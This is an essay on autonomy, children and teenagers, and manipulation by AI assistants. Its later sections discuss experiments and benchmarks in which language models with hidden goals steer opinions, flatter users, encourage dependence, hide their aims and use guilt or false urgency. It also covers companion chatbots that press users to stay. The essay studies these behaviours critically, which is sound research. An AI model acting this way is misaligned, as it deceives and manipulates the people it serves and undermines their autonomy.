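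Amy Mullin thinks children can be autonomous much earlier. In *Children, Autonomy, and Care* (2007) and later work, she argues that even young children can have local autonomy over matters they care about. They need to care fairly steadily, and to have enough self-control and understanding to act on what they care about, but they needn't have examined their values. A six-year-old who gets up early every morning to feed her rabbit meets this standard. If her parents give the rabbit away while she is at school, they have overridden something that was hers to care about, and even as her parents they need a good reason to do that.

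Mullin and Schapiro disagree less about the rabbit than it first seems, since Schapiro could say that the girl already has a settled will in that one area. They disagree more about a child's passing wishes and about who has to justify what. Mullin thinks adults must always justify interfering with something a child cares about.

Both views suggest that a child gains authority as her abilities grow. Andrew Franklin-Hall doubts that this is the full explanation. In *On Becoming an Adult* (2013), he observes that some teenagers reason as well as many adults, yet we make them stay at school and don't do the same to a forty-year-old who reasons badly. He argues that the stage of life matters too. A forty-year-old is in the middle of the only adult life she will have, so anyone who makes her decisions for her is taking over that life. A fifteen-year-old is still preparing for hers, and a few more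 years of limited authority don't stop her from governing it later.

This explains why compulsory schooling seems less insulting than compulsory evening classes for adults. It doesn't justify every restriction on a teenager, since most of what happens to her at fifteen has little to do with preparing for anything. The argument is weakest for a fifteen-year-old with a terminal illness, who will not live to become an independent adult.

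### Assent, understanding and best interests

Bioethics has a practice for sharing decisions among children, parents and courts. Assent is a child's agreement, which doctors seek and give weight to although it lacks the legal force of consent. US research regulations define it as affirmative agreement, so a child who merely fails to object has not assented. In a 1995 policy statement, the American Academy of Pediatrics asked doctors to help a child understand her condition, tell her what to expect, check that nobody is putting undue pressure on her, and then ask whether she is willing to accept the treatment. The statement also said that doctors shouldn't ask unless they intend to take the answer seriously, and that they should tell her if the treatment will go ahead whatever she says.

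Older children can sometimes consent for themselves. Victoria Gillick, an English mother, went to court over official advice that doctors could prescribe contraception to girls under sixteen without telling their parents, and she lost in the House of Lords in 1985. Lord Scarman held that a parent's right to decide gives way once a child has "sufficient understanding and intelligence" to grasp fully what is proposed. Lord Fraser added conditions for contraception, including that the doctor can't persuade the girl to tell her parents and that her best interests require the advice or treatment. The Gillick test is capacity-based because it depends on the girl's ability to understand the particular decision rather than on her age.

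When a child can't decide, adults usually apply the best-interests standard, which requires them to choose what is best for her overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* notes that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child makes a child's best interests "a primary consideration". The Convention also gives children who can form views a right to express them, and requires adults to give those views weight according to the child's age and maturity.

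When these standards conflict, the outcome depends mostly on what is at stake. US regulations normally treat a child's refusal as final if a study offers her no direct benefit, but her parents can overrule her if it offers an important benefit that she can't get elsewhere. English courts have treated a competent child's refusal as weaker than her consent. In 1992 the Court of Appeal authorised treatment for a sixteen-year-old with anorexia against her wishes. Wicclair's complaint about adult patients applies here too, because a girl who can consent to treatment but not refuse it has only partial control over the decision.

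In another English case, a fifteen-year-old Jehovah's Witness with leukaemia refused blood transfusions, and his parents supported him. The judge found him intelligent but doubted that he grasped how he would die, and authorised the transfusions. The boy still refused blood when he turned eighteen, and he died. When the judge ruled, nobody could have known that the boy would hold the same faith at eighteen. Franklin-Hall's argument supports the judge, because the boy did get to decide as an adult. Mullin's argument shows more clearly what the boy lost, because for more than two years doctors could override what he cared about most.

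### When children can decide

Lois Weithorn and Susan Campbell (1982) asked 96 people, 24 each aged 9, 14, 18 and 21, to make hypothetical treatment decisions about diabetes, epilepsy, depression and bed-wetting. The researchers scored whether participants made a choice, whether it was reasonable, what reasons they gave and how well they understood the facts. The 14-year-olds generally did as well as the adults. The 9-year-olds understood less and reasoned less well, but they too tended to make reasonable choices. The participants were healthy, mostly middle-class and of high intelligence, and their answers had no consequences for them.

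Irma Hein and colleagues (2014) used a version of the MacArthur test of the four abilities to interview 161 Dutch patients aged 6 to 18 whose doctors had invited them to join an actual medical study. Experts judged 54 of the children, about a third, unable to consent. Children younger than 9.6 years were unlikely to be competent, while those older than 11.2 were probably competent. The best single cut-off was 10.4 years, though it would still have misclassified roughly one child in six.

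Grace Icenogle and colleagues (2019) studied two broad abilities in 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 from eleven countries. The cognitive capacity that supports logical thinking reached adult levels at around sixteen, while the ability to hold back when something is emotional, exciting or risky went on developing past eighteen. The study compared people of different ages rather than following the same people as they grew up, but an earlier experiment by Margo Gardner and Laurence Steinberg (2005) points the same way. Its 306 participants took more risks with peers present than alone, and the effect was stronger in adolescents and young adults than in older adults.

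These studies put the age of competence anywhere from eleven to sixteen, largely because they measured different things. Agreeing to a study that a doctor has just explained is easier than weighing treatments for epilepsy, and both are quite different from deciding something during a quarrel.

The gap that Icenogle and colleagues found matters for an assistant that responds to emotion. A fifteen-year-old may be able to weigh the facts about contraception nearly as well as an adult, but be much worse at leaving a conversation with a companion chatbot that begs her to stay. The assistant's replies can affect how calm she is, and therefore how well she decides as well as what she decides. That is a reason to give her more information and put less emotional pressure on her. A rule that gives teenagers less of everything would withhold facts she could use.

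None of these researchers studied conversations with AI, and a chatbot may not affect teenagers the way a group of friends does. But younger teenagers may be particularly open to its influence. KPUG's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* reports that earlier research by the advocacy group Common Sense Media found 13- and 14-year-olds significantly more likely than older teenagers to trust a chatbot's advice.

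### A nine-year-old

Joe is nine and has asthma. He has stopped using his daily inhaler, and the assistant tries *selective persuasion*, telling him that his football team needs him on Saturday but not that the inhaler may give him a sore throat. Using the inhaler is clearly in his interests, and on Schapiro's view the assistant isn't overriding a settled decision. His parents have the authority to make him use it, but that authority comes with responsibility for him, and a software company doesn't gain that authority just because he asks its assistant a question. The assistant can mention football, which Joe does care about, but it should also mention the sore throat. Otherwise, if his throat gets sore, he will learn that the assistant leaves things out.

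The *farewell appeal* is worse for Joe than for Tom. Tom can work out why a company might want its product to say "I'll miss you", but Joe may simply believe it. On Christman's test, Joe can't assess how his wish to stay arose, and on the skills view, he is still learning to stop things when he has to. If Joe has made the assistant play a dragon in a game, the dragon can be sad when the knight rides home, because pretending is good for him, but its sadness shouldn't keep him from going to supper.

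When Joe complains that his friend Sam cheated at a game, an assistant offering *one-sided validation* would agree that Sam was mean. Mullin would have the assistant take the quarrel seriously because Joe cares about it. On both the relational and skills views, it should then ask him what Sam would say. Unlike Leila, who has had decades to learn to ask herself that question, Joe is only starting.

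The accounts place fewer limits on the *personal verdict*. If Joe asks whether he should tell his mother that he broke a window, the assistant can say yes. Adults give children moral guidance all the time, and he can't work out every rule for himself. But if his parents are separating and he asks which of them he should live with, the assistant should withhold its verdict, because a court may want to hear what Joe thinks and the verdict could easily become his answer. The assistant should tell him that he doesn't have to choose, and that he can say how he feels to someone whose job is to listen.

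### A fifteen-year-old

Hana is fifteen, has a curved spine and has decided against surgery. An assistant that responds by promising how she would look in photographs is using the kind of appeal that a fifteen-year-old is probably worst at resisting. Weithorn and Campbell's results suggest that she could handle the real figures, including the risks and the length of the recovery. Her parents might argue that surgery would keep more of her future open, and they may be right, but they can make that argument to her openly. Every account implies that she should get the same facts as an adult, and she can't show the understanding that Gillick's test requires without them.

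Hana shouldn't get the *farewell appeal* either. If she argues with her father about how late she can stay out, the assistant has good reason to avoid both *one-sided validation* and automatic support for him, because she will live with him for several more years and needs the relationship to work. But if a teenager describes violence at home, the assistant should help her reach another adult and should not suggest that she consider her father's feelings.

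If she asks whether to break up with her boyfriend, the assistant can give its view with reasons, as it would to the woman with the unhappy marriage, and leave her plenty of room to disagree. Most relationships at fifteen end anyway, so a mistake would do little harm, and she learns something by deciding. Franklin-Hall's argument supports more resistance if she asks whether to leave school. The assistant should say plainly that leaving would be hard to reverse, and encourage her to talk to people who know her before she acts.

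Franklin-Hall's view also permits an assistant to withhold an answer to help a teenager build skills, though doing so to an adult would be paternalistic. At fifteen, it is still proper for other people to set her exercises. In August 2026 OpenAI began placing teenagers in a version of its chatbot that guides them through some homework questions step by step (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). They can skip the steps by choosing "Show me the answer", according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*.

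### Private questions about health

Several accounts require more freedom for young people than cautious adults might like, most clearly in health. Suppose Hana asks how the contraceptive pill works and whether it would affect her migraines. If she can understand the answer, the reasoning in Gillick supports giving it to her without telling her parents. Following Lord Fraser, the assistant can suggest that she talk to them, and to a doctor, because some pills are unsafe for people with certain migraines. It should answer her question whether or not she agrees. An assistant has even less reason than a doctor to refuse, since it is only giving her information.

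Joe also has a claim to privacy, though a smaller one. If he is embarrassed about wetting the bed, the assistant can tell him it is common and a doctor can help, without alerting anybody. If he says an adult has told him to keep a secret about touching, it should tell him this isn't his fault and urge him to straight away tell an adult he trusts.

Parental controls can undercut this freedom. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* states that eligible US teenagers can connect their medical records to ChatGPT and that a parent with a linked account can switch off the health feature. That seems right for a thirteen-year-old who doesn't understand what she is sharing. But a parent could also use it to stop a competent sixteen-year-old from asking about her own prescription, which is close to the control Gillick sought in court and was denied. Alerts to parents about danger to a child's life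 are easier to defend, because a doctor would also break confidence in such a case.

The tone of an answer can matter as much as whether the assistant is allowed to give it. Tech Policy Press' *Teen safety is the price of admission for OpenAI and its peers* observes that teenagers take the tone of a refusal as a sign of whether a system is judging them. A girl who asks about the pill and gets a flat "no" may not ask anyone else.

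### OpenAI's Under-18 Principles

In December 2025, OpenAI added Under-18 Principles, which cover users aged 13 to 17, to its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments: the model should put teenagers' safety first even when that conflicts with other goals, encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help, avoid both condescending to teenagers and treating them as adults, and set clear expectations. It should also take extra care with subjects such as self-harm, sexual roleplay, disordered eating and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour.

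The first commitment is a narrower version of the best-interests standard, since a child's interests include learning and privacy as well as safety. Relational theorists would recommend encouraging offline support, provided the people offline are kind. Treating teenagers as teenagers comes closest to Franklin-Hall's view, because it depends on their stage of life and not on what any one of them can understand. Clear expectations address the procedural concern by helping them judge what is influencing them. None of the four commitments resembles the Gillick test. They give no extra latitude to a seventeen-year-old who understands a risk as well as any adult, although a developer would struggle to test her understanding fairly in a chat.

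The August 2026 revision directly addresses the *farewell appeal*. When OpenAI launched the version of ChatGPT for teenagers, it explained that the assistant should not use romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. "I'll miss you" breaks the rule against implying feelings and arguably the one against encouraging dependence.

OpenAI then rewrote the whole Spec on October 29, 2026. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the new version as built around five values. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, lists them as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The commitment to put teenagers' safety first fits best under minimising harm, and it could conflict with human agency whenever Hana wants to make a risky choice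 for herself.

The ranking of instructions in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) determines which side prevails. OpenAI can set rules that vary with a user's age, and neither users nor developers can override them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found this ranking fundamentally unchanged in the October version. OpenAI still has stricter rules for teenagers. Two days after that rewrite, Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reported that the company would cut the practical information about weapons that ChatGPT gives to under-18s.

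Rules about subject matter are easier to enforce than rules about relationships. In March 2026 OpenAI released safety policies that other developers can use to filter what teenagers see, covering categories such as graphic violence and dangerous challenges. A reply that unfairly takes Hana's side against her father fits none of the categories. According to *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI's partner everyone.AI has drafted a policy on exclusivity and overreliance, which would come closer to covering such a reply.

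The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the August launch. It found that ChatGPT still talked like a friend when teenagers treated it like a person. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, but failed to refer teenagers to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where it should have. More than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent produced no alert when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. The institute, which receives some of its funding from AI companies, rated the product an unacceptable risk for under-18s. Its testers were not teenagers in trouble, so the results describe ChatGPT's responses, not their effects on readers.

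### Guessing a user's age

Rules for teenagers help only if the company knows which users are teenagers. OpenAI began estimating ages on its consumer plans in January 2026 (*Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). The system uses signs such as when someone is active, what they discuss and the age they gave. When the estimate is uncertain, OpenAI applies the teenage version and lets adults prove their age.

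Even a good age predictor makes many mistakes when most users are adults. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are minors, and the system identifies 90 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the 900 adults. It then puts 135 people in the teenage version, of whom 45, or a third, are adults. The other 10 minors get the adult version. These figures are invented, but the pattern holds for any predictor of this kind. A company can usually reduce one type of error only by increasing the other.

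An adult placed in the teenage version loses some authority over her own choices and may have to hand over an identity document to get it back, while a minor placed in the adult version loses protection and has little reason to report the mistake. That difference supports OpenAI's cautious default, as long as proving one's age is easy and private. The default doesn't help when the system assigns the wrong age group with high confidence. The Youth AI Safety Institute registered test accounts as adults and used them over many days. None switched to the teenage version, even when testers said they were thirteen and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

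Age prediction fits Franklin-Hall's view best, because it sorts people by stage of life. It fits Gillick badly, because it estimates Hana's age rather than what she understands. Joe is too young for any version, since OpenAI requires users to be at least thirteen. Children his age use chatbots anyway. In the institute's 2026 survey, 67% of 9- to 17-year-olds had used one.

### California's law on companion chatbots

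California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, took effect at the start of 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but not, for example, bots that only handle customer service. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts, which must include referring them to crisis services.

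Operators have further duties towards users they know to be minors. They must tell these users that the chatbot is an AI and, by default, remind them at least every three hours to take a break. They must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. Anyone harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

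The disclosures and reminders reflect a procedural view, since they give a young user facts and a chance to pause, then leave the decision to her. The rules on suicide and sexual content are protective and would apply however well she understood the risk, as the best-interests standard requires. The law does not distinguish between Joe and a seventeen-year-old. Its extra duties depend on what an operator knows about a user's age, which gives companies little incentive to find out how old their users are. Lawyers may disagree about whether a predicted age counts as knowledge.

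SB 243 barely addresses the four test behaviours. An earlier draft would have required operators to stop chatbots from using unpredictable rewards to keep people engaged, but legislators removed that requirement. The only relevant provision left is a reminder after three hours of use. A companion that keeps Hana for an extra twenty minutes every night by telling her it will be lonely would never reach that threshold.

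## Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Whether a companion chatbot wrongs Hana by keeping her talking depends on how it influences her. All the families of accounts treat manipulation as a threat to autonomy, but they fit different definitions of it, so this is the first point on which they clearly disagree.

Manipulation is roughly influence that uses neither force nor honest reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives examples such as nagging, guilt trips, exaggeration and making someone doubt her own judgment. It is hard to find a feature they all share.

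Two invented cases help compare the definitions. In the first, an assistant tells Owen, "I'd like you to give blood on Saturday, and I'm going to appeal to your pity." It then describes a girl with leukaemia who needs transfusions. In the second, Owen asks about a local vote on a tram line, and within ten minutes the assistant gives him twenty-five accurate facts in favour of the tram, far more than he can check or weigh.

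### Influence that bypasses reason

One idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's thinking, as subliminal advertising would if it worked the way people imagine. Taken strictly, this excludes most ordinary manipulation. A woman who gives in to a guilt trip has usually thought about what to do and taken her guilt into account.

A looser version counts any influence that isn't rational as manipulation. Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that plenty of harmless influence isn't rational. For example, a man who wears a suit to an interview gives the employer very little evidence of what he is like on other days, and a gruesome picture on a cigarette packet may tell smokers nothing new.

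This definition suits capacity-based accounts, since it concerns whether people get to use their ability to understand and reason. But it handles Owen's cases badly. On the strict version, neither is manipulation, because he thinks about both the girl and the tram. On the loose version, the appeal to pity is manipulation and the flood of facts isn't. That seems the wrong way round, because he knows what the assistant is doing when it describes the girl but doesn't know how it chose the facts about the tram.

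### Influence that induces faulty attitudes

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that there are standards for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that manipulating someone means trying to make theirs fall short. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention can also fall short, when someone dwells on something that matters less to the choice. Iago manipulates Othello by making him jealous of a faithful wife. *Interpersonal Manipulation* rejects this approach but calls it the most influential.

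Under Noggle's definition, the appeal to Owen's pity is acceptable if the girl exists and needs the blood. If the assistant invented her, it manipulated him, even though it announced what it was doing. The tram facts give him no false beliefs, but they may still distort his attention if twenty are about journey times and none is about the cost. Because the definition counts distorted attention as well as false belief, it also covers Marta, whose assistant told her nothing false about chemotherapy.

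This view needs a standard for deciding which attitudes are faulty. Noggle used the influencer's own standards, so a preacher who frightens people with a hell he sincerely fears isn't manipulating them. This approach is hard to apply to a language model, because it isn't clear that a model regards any emotion as fitting. Other philosophers prefer objective standards, which fit substantive accounts of autonomy but would require a developer to decide how much guilt Leila ought to feel about her sister. Using the standards of the person being influenced, such as what a cellist would want to know about her fingers, would fit content-neutral accounts and the capacity-based requirement of understanding.

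Nagging is a problem for Noggle's theory, because a teenager who nags for a phone needn't deceive anyone or stir up an unsuitable emotion. Some philosophers define at least part of manipulation as pressure too weak to be coercion. Faden, Beauchamp and Nancy King gave the example of a patient who takes a drug only because his doctor will be upset if he doesn't. In 2025 Noggle tried to fit pressure into his theory by arguing that it gets people to act against their better judgment, which is another kind of mistake. That describes Tom fairly well if he lingers after "I'll miss you" while thinking he should be in bed. It doesn't describe every parent who buys the phone, since some reasonably decide that peace is worth the money.

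### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. To manipulate someone is to intentionally influence her decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she decides, in a way she isn't aware of and couldn't easily discover. They observe that people who learn they have been manipulated feel "played".

This definition fits procedural accounts that include a historical condition like Christman's, because people can't reflect on an influence they can't see. It doesn't fit Frankfurt's theory, in which the source of a desire is irrelevant. Owen's assistant declared its appeal to pity, so by this definition it didn't manipulate him. Presenting the tram facts is manipulation if the assistant hides that it is arguing for one side, but probably not if it first says that it will leave out the objections.

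One objection is that some manipulation is open. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* takes two examples from other philosophers. In one, Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father keeps telling her that he and her mother will be "sick with fear". She can see what he is doing, but she feels so guilty that she cancels. In the other, a woman is recovering from alcoholism. A rival for promotion drinks in front of her and offers her drinks, without hiding his aim, until she relapses.

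Susser and colleagues suspect that most such cases are failed attempts to hide an influence. They argue that people who know about an influence can take it into account like any other. Klenk replies that this makes manipulation depend on how alert the victim is. On their view, a car salesman's flattery is no longer manipulation if the buyer sees through it, and if she could have seen through it but didn't, she seems partly at fault. He also worries that governments would respond by educating the public instead of restraining the manipulators.

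The salesman is the easier case, since Susser and colleagues can say that he tried to manipulate the buyer and failed. That reply may even work for Janice, who could have decided that a holiday wasn't worth her parents' misery. It doesn't work for the recovering alcoholic, because knowing what her rival is doing doesn't help her resist. Telling people about an influence removes one threat to their autonomy but can leave another in place.

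### Influence indifferent to reasons

On Klenk's definition, someone manipulates a person if he chooses a method to get her to do, think or feel something without regard to whether that method shows her any reasons she has for doing so. He first called this careless influence, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) he prefers "indifferent" because many manipulators are very careful. He borrows the philosopher Moti Gorin's example of a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because she expects arguments to win, and who would use slogans if they worked better.

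On this definition, whether the two messages to Owen are manipulative depends on why the assistant sent them, not just on what they say. The story of the girl is honest persuasion if the assistant told it because it shows what a pint of blood can do. It is manipulation if the developer trained the assistant to send whatever produces the most donors, even though the story is true and the assistant declared its purpose. The same goes for the tram facts.

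The definition also allows for manipulation that nobody intended. Susser and colleagues require manipulators to act intentionally, but a system that learns which messages work may arrive at methods its developers never thought of. Klenk's later version depends only on why the system chose its method. If the system chose a method because that method kept people watching, and showing them reasons played no part in the choice, the influence is manipulative.

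Klenk's definition is the closest of the four to relational accounts, especially Westlund's, because it concerns whether the influencer treats someone as a person who can weigh and answer reasons. It doesn't describe any loss to the person influenced, and Klenk says he is defining manipulative action rather than what it is to be manipulated. Suppose a drug company trains a chatbot only to increase sales, and it happens to give one patient exactly the facts she needs. The chatbot's influence is manipulative by his definition, but her decision could be as autonomous as any other. The definition therefore gives developers a good rule for training but can't show whether a particular user lost anything.

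The *selective persuasion* of Marta is manipulation on every definition except the strict version of bypassing reason, so on three of the four. The assistant distorted her attention, hid how it had chosen its figures, and brought up the wedding to move her rather than to inform her. The *personal verdict* isn't manipulation on any of the definitions, provided the assistant is only answering the woman's question and isn't trying to get her to leave her husband. Whether the *one-sided validation* is manipulation depends on why the assistant took Leila's side. If training rewarded it for pleasing users whatever the facts, Klenk's definition probably applies.

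### What makes conversational AI persuasive

Owen's flood of facts is realistic. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, later published in *Science*, with 76,977 adults in the UK. The researchers told each of 19 language models to persuade participants to take one side of one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation that averaged nine minutes, and the researchers compared their opinions with those of people who had no such conversation.

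Conversations with two of the models changed opinions 41% and 52% more than 200-word messages written by the same models. In the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

How developers trained a model mattered more than its size. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be equally large, differed by 3.5 points, more than the researchers would expect from a hundred times as much computing power. The researchers also tried training for persuasion directly. At each turn, a model wrote at least twelve possible replies, and a second model picked the one it predicted would change the person's opinion most. This added 2.3 points to the effect of the open models they tested.

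Models that the researchers told to use facts and evidence shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling models to recast arguments in moral terms worked less well than telling them only to be persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added only 0.4 points on average. Models that made more checkable claims tended to persuade more. One version of GPT-4o made over 25 such claims in a typical conversation when told to use facts.

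About 81% of the models' 466,769 claims were accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the researchers asked that same version of GPT-4o for facts, its accuracy was 62%, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate.

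The persuasion doesn't seem to have depended on the false claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but didn't become significantly more persuasive. A flood of accurate claims might therefore persuade about as well as inaccurate ones, and a rule that required only accuracy would do little to help Owen.

These results are mildly reassuring if manipulation means bypassing reason, because the models did best when they gave people something to think about. They are much less reassuring on Klenk's definition, because a system that picks the most persuasive of twelve replies is indifferent to reasons in his sense, even if every reply is true. The false claims also matter to capacity-based accounts, since someone persuaded by them may not understand what she now supports.

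Unlike most voters, paid participants have a reason to keep reading, so these methods may work less well outside an experiment. However, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than people who are good at persuasion.

### The attempt and the effect

Google DeepMind researchers Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) studied manipulation more directly in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They define it as influencing someone's decision by deliberately getting round or weakening her capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. This combines the first two definitions above. They think the attempt always does some harm, even if it fails, because it disrespects the person's judgment. The outcome is a separate harm only if she changes her mind or behaviour in a way that is bad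 for her. By contrast, the EU's ban on manipulative AI applies only if the manipulation causes significant harm or is likely to.

In nine experiments, 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. A third read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. In half of these conversations the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative techniques, and in the other half they told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. Participants could then act on their opinion, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment.

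The table shows how many people switched to the side that the cards or the model favoured after starting on the opposite side.

| Subject | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Food supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On policy and investment, the model clearly did better than the cards, but telling it to manipulate did not significantly change how many people switched. On supplements, only the model told to manipulate did better than the cards. Participants found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on that subject, perhaps because of its safety training. The supplement cards also looked like customer reviews and were unusually persuasive.

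Effects on behaviour were smaller. About 60% of those who talked to the model about investment staked a small bonus on their chosen strategy, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. The model also raised the share who signed a petition, from 34% to about 40%. It had no clear effect on donations or on anything people did about the supplements.

To measure attempts at manipulation, the researchers had a language model check the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, including false promises and appeals to guilt and fear. The checking model found at least one technique in 30% of Gemini's replies when Gemini had instructions to manipulate and in 9% when it didn't, yet Gemini changed about as many minds without the instructions as with them. In an exploratory analysis, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of opinion, while disparaging other groups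 and casting doubt on other sources of information were associated with more. The techniques are also hard to identify. On a set of difficult examples, the checking model agreed with human raters only 57% of the time.

Participants in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the British and American results were usually similar. Indian participants were more likely to act on their opinions about policy and health, although fewer of them had strengthened those opinions. The comparisons pool people who talked to the model with people who read the cards, so the differences may partly reflect a general willingness to sign or donate. They are still a good reason not to assume that a result from one country holds in another.

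The rival definitions give very different counts of manipulation here. The version of Gemini instructed not to deceive used one of the eight techniques in only 9% of its replies. But it had a hidden goal in every conversation, so Susser and colleagues might count most of those conversations as attempted manipulation.

### Manipulation over several turns

A manipulator can also act gradually over a conversation, for instance by winning someone's trust first and using it later. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 invented situations, such as a user planning a career or wanting comfort. In each, the model had a private instruction stating its main objective and talked for four turns with a second model that played a user with particular weaknesses. A third model rated the first model for 15 strategies, including flattery, false urgency and encouraging dependence.

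The 13 models flattered users, held back their abilities or concealed what they were trying to do, but none flatly denied a fact when the user challenged it. Manipulation was most common in conversations about life plans, purchases and politics. Flattery and encouragement of dependence were most common when the user wanted emotional support. Four of the five most capable models also had the highest manipulation scores. GPT-5.4 was the exception, which suggests that a developer can make a model more capable without making it more manipulative.

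The benchmark is better evidence of what models will attempt than of what works on people. The simulated user's resistance fell sharply as the manipulation scores rose, and of the 15 strategies, emotional blackmail had the strongest correlation with lost resistance. Among Akbulut and colleagues' human participants, appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change of opinion. The two studies covered different subjects, but a language model playing a vulnerable person may give in where a real person would be annoyed. Akbulut and colleagues also ran simulated conversations, and found manipulative techniques in about twice as many replies as in the conversations with real people. The rating model in *CogManip* also read the assistant's private reasoning, so its scores could reflect a hidden aim that never affected what the user saw.

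### What a change of belief leaves open

Together these experiments show that AI can change people's opinions in minutes and can change some of their choices, and that the number of manipulative phrases it uses is a poor predictor of how many people it will sway. None of them shows that anyone lost autonomy, because a change of belief is evidence only of influence, and no account treats influence alone as a loss of autonomy. A pupil who comes to accept evolution because of a good teacher may be entirely autonomous. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because honest arguments may have produced some of the effect.

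The philosopher Sarah Buss doubts that even successful manipulation undermines autonomy. She argues that the manipulator leaves his target to make her own choice, and usually depends on her making it. She adds that autonomous people wouldn't want to be rid of all manipulation, because courtship is full of it. Buss is right that a manipulated person normally keeps the capacity to choose. Marta still has her values and her ability to reason, but she has booked a treatment that may make her lose what she most wants to protect. If autonomy includes being able to pursue one's own aims, false or missing information can reduce it.

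A better experiment would test how people respond when they learn how the assistant changed their opinions. Suppose several thousand people have Owen's conversation about the tram, and many of them come to support it. A week later, the researchers divide these people at random into four groups. One group learns how the assistant persuaded them, including its goal and how it selected the facts. Another gets the facts it left out. A third gets both, and the last gets neither. Everyone then gives their opinion again and says whether they are content to hold it. The last group serves as a control, because opinions drift back even without this information.

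If people give up their new opinion after learning only about the method, the opinion fails Christman's test. If they don't object to the method but change their minds when they learn the missing facts, the problem was their understanding, which matters most on capacity-based accounts. To test Westlund's view, the researchers could also have each person discuss the tram with an opponent and see whether she responds to objections or just repeats what the assistant told her. Frankfurt's theory requires only that she be content with her opinion before these tests. On Klenk's definition, none of the results would show whether the assistant acted manipulatively, so the researchers would have to examine how its developer trained it.

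Someone might be furious with the assistant and still think the tram is a good idea, so the researchers should ask about her opinion and her anger separately. She might also judge the assistant's methods too generously because she now shares its opinion. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people discuss a topic with an AI, and participants rated it as more trustworthy and competent when it shared their opinion. It would be safer for someone other than the assistant to explain the methods.

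Researchers could run a simple version of this with little extra work. After taking their last measurement, Akbulut and colleagues explained their experiments to participants with a video, a text and a compulsory quiz. They could ask the policy question again after the quiz. This would work less well for the investments and supplements, because the explanation also tells participants that the products don't exist.

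## Whether chosen emotional dependence reduces autonomy

Explaining an assistant's methods changes little for someone who already understands them and is happy with the result. Henrik is 68 and has talked to an AI companion every evening since his wife died. He knows it is software that a company runs for profit. He has thought about whether this is a good way to spend his evenings and decided that it is. He sleeps badly on nights when the app is down.

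Henrik is emotionally dependent on the companion, meaning roughly that he feels he needs it and is distressed without it. That isn't a defect in itself, since most happily married people depend on each other in the same way. But the main accounts of autonomy differ on whether he now governs his life less than he did.

### Why the accounts disagree about Henrik

A procedural theorist has little reason to think Henrik's dependence reduces his autonomy. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) contrasts serving someone's immediate desires, such as by handing a cigarette to a person trying to quit, with serving the desires they want to have. Henrik isn't trying to give up his companion. At worst he resembles Frankfurt's willing addict, who takes the drug freely. Christman would ask whether Henrik would feel alienated from his desire for the companion if he reflected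 on how he came to have it. Henrik already knows most of that history and doesn't mind it.

A relational theorist would ask who else is in Henrik's life and who controls the companion. The company could change the companion's personality at any time, and Oshana would count that power against his autonomy. If he has stopped seeing the friends who used to argue with him, he has also lost the people most likely to ask him to defend his opinions. Both facts hold even if he approves of his dependence. The relational objection is much weaker if his daughter still visits every Sunday and he could easily move to another product.

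On a capacity-based account, it is too early to say whether Henrik's dependence reduces his autonomy. He would pass any test of decision-making capacity, but Meyers's view also requires him to keep up the skills of running his life, such as working out what he feels and telling other people. The companion could be eroding these skills or giving him practice in them. *Who's in Charge?* holds, however, that losing a skill disempowers someone only if they need it to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on them.

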